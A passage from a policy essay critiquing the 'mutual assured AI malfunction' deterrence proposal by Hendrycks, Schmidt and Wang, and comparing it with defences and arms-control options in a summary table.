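In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that would achieve it. Rivals might start with spying and covert hacking, then damage power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the major powers. To make this deterrence more stable, they suggest an agreed ladder of escalation, more transparency, and data centres far from cities.

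*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that deterrence works only if the defender can carry out its threat, there is some chance that it will, and the other side believes it will be left alone if it complies. The proposal has difficulty meeting each of these conditions.

A rival can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to how close a country is to a breakthrough, since better algorithms can't be photographed. Sabotage may also only delay a project. If a rival noticed 60% of attempts and stopped 70% of those, it would stop 42% of all attempts. A country that made three independent attempts would then have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Threats that are unlikely to be carried out can still deter if the punishment is severe enough, but losing a few months of training isn't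 that severe. Bombing would do more harm, though it would not destroy copies of the model held elsewhere.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. The proposal is mainly aimed at AI systems that improve AI without people, but companies hand over such work gradually. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy make a similar objection and contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a launched missile is unmistakable. If nobody can see the threshold, a cautious country cannot know that it is safe from attack. Its rivals would also gain commercially from slowing its permitted projects, so their promise to leave it alone would be hard to believe.

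Escalation is the most serious objection to threatening sabotage. Large training runs often fail by accident, so a government could blame a rival for a hardware fault, or mistake real sabotage for a fault and not be deterred. If it responded by attacking the rival's data centres, two nuclear-armed states could go to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly reply that governments may attempt sabotage even without a doctrine for it. That is a good reason to agree on limits and keep emergency channels open, but a weaker reason to rely on the threat.

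### Defences that make conversion less useful

Vaccines, air filters and software patches help no matter who caused the harm, so a government can invest in them without judging anyone's intent. They also protect against natural epidemics and accidents. An attacker who expects to do little damage has less reason to turn a dual-use capability into a weapon.

Small differences in protection can determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out. If each infected person infects three others on average, the tenth round of infection from a single case produces about 59,000 new cases. Measures that cut transmission by 60% reduce that average to 1.2, and the tenth round produces about six new cases. A 70% cut reduces the average to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out.

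Defences have to arrive in time. Britain approved the first of the main covid vaccines 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days, which would still be too late to prevent the first wave of a fast epidemic. Ventilation and stocks of good masks are useful sooner because people can use them before they know what the pathogen is.

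A software patch can be available before an attack and still not prevent it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited in March 2017, two months before the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

An attacker may choose a weapon that the defences don't cover. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives France's Maginot Line as an example of deterring an enemy by making an attack likely to fail, but the Germans went around it in 1940. Some defences also look threatening. A country that vaccinates its army against a rare disease may fear an attack or be planning one. Resilience offers much less against nuclear weapons. The American, British and Canadian leaders declared in 1945 that there could be no adequate military defence against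 them, and no country has since found one against a large attack.

The options compare as follows:

| Option | Conversion time | Visibility | Motive | Damage if conversion happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership, as planned in 1946 | Long for licensed work, short if a host seizes a plant | Much better, because any unauthorised plant is a violation | Less rivalry if all major powers join | Little change |
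| Joint companies such as Urenco | No change | Better inside the plant | Less need for a national plant | No change |
| Fuel guarantees | Longer if a country decides not to build a plant | Little change | Weaker for countries worried about supply | No change |
| Allied AI project | Little change for members, possibly longer for countries denied chips | Better among members | Less competition among allies, perhaps more with outsiders | Little change |
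| Ban on destructive satellite tests | Slightly longer for newcomers | Violations are obvious | Little change | Less debris in peacetime, no limit in war |
| Openness by the holder | No change unless it gives up equipment or material | Much better if records are good | Rivals have less reason to arm | No change |
| Threatened sabotage | Longer if sabotage works | Worse if projects go into hiding | Weaker or stronger, depending on whether states feel safe when they comply | Possibly worse, through escalation |
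| Resilience | No change | Little change, though faster detection of outbreaks helps | Weaker if attacks seem likely to fail | Much less for disease and hacking, little less for nuclear weapons |
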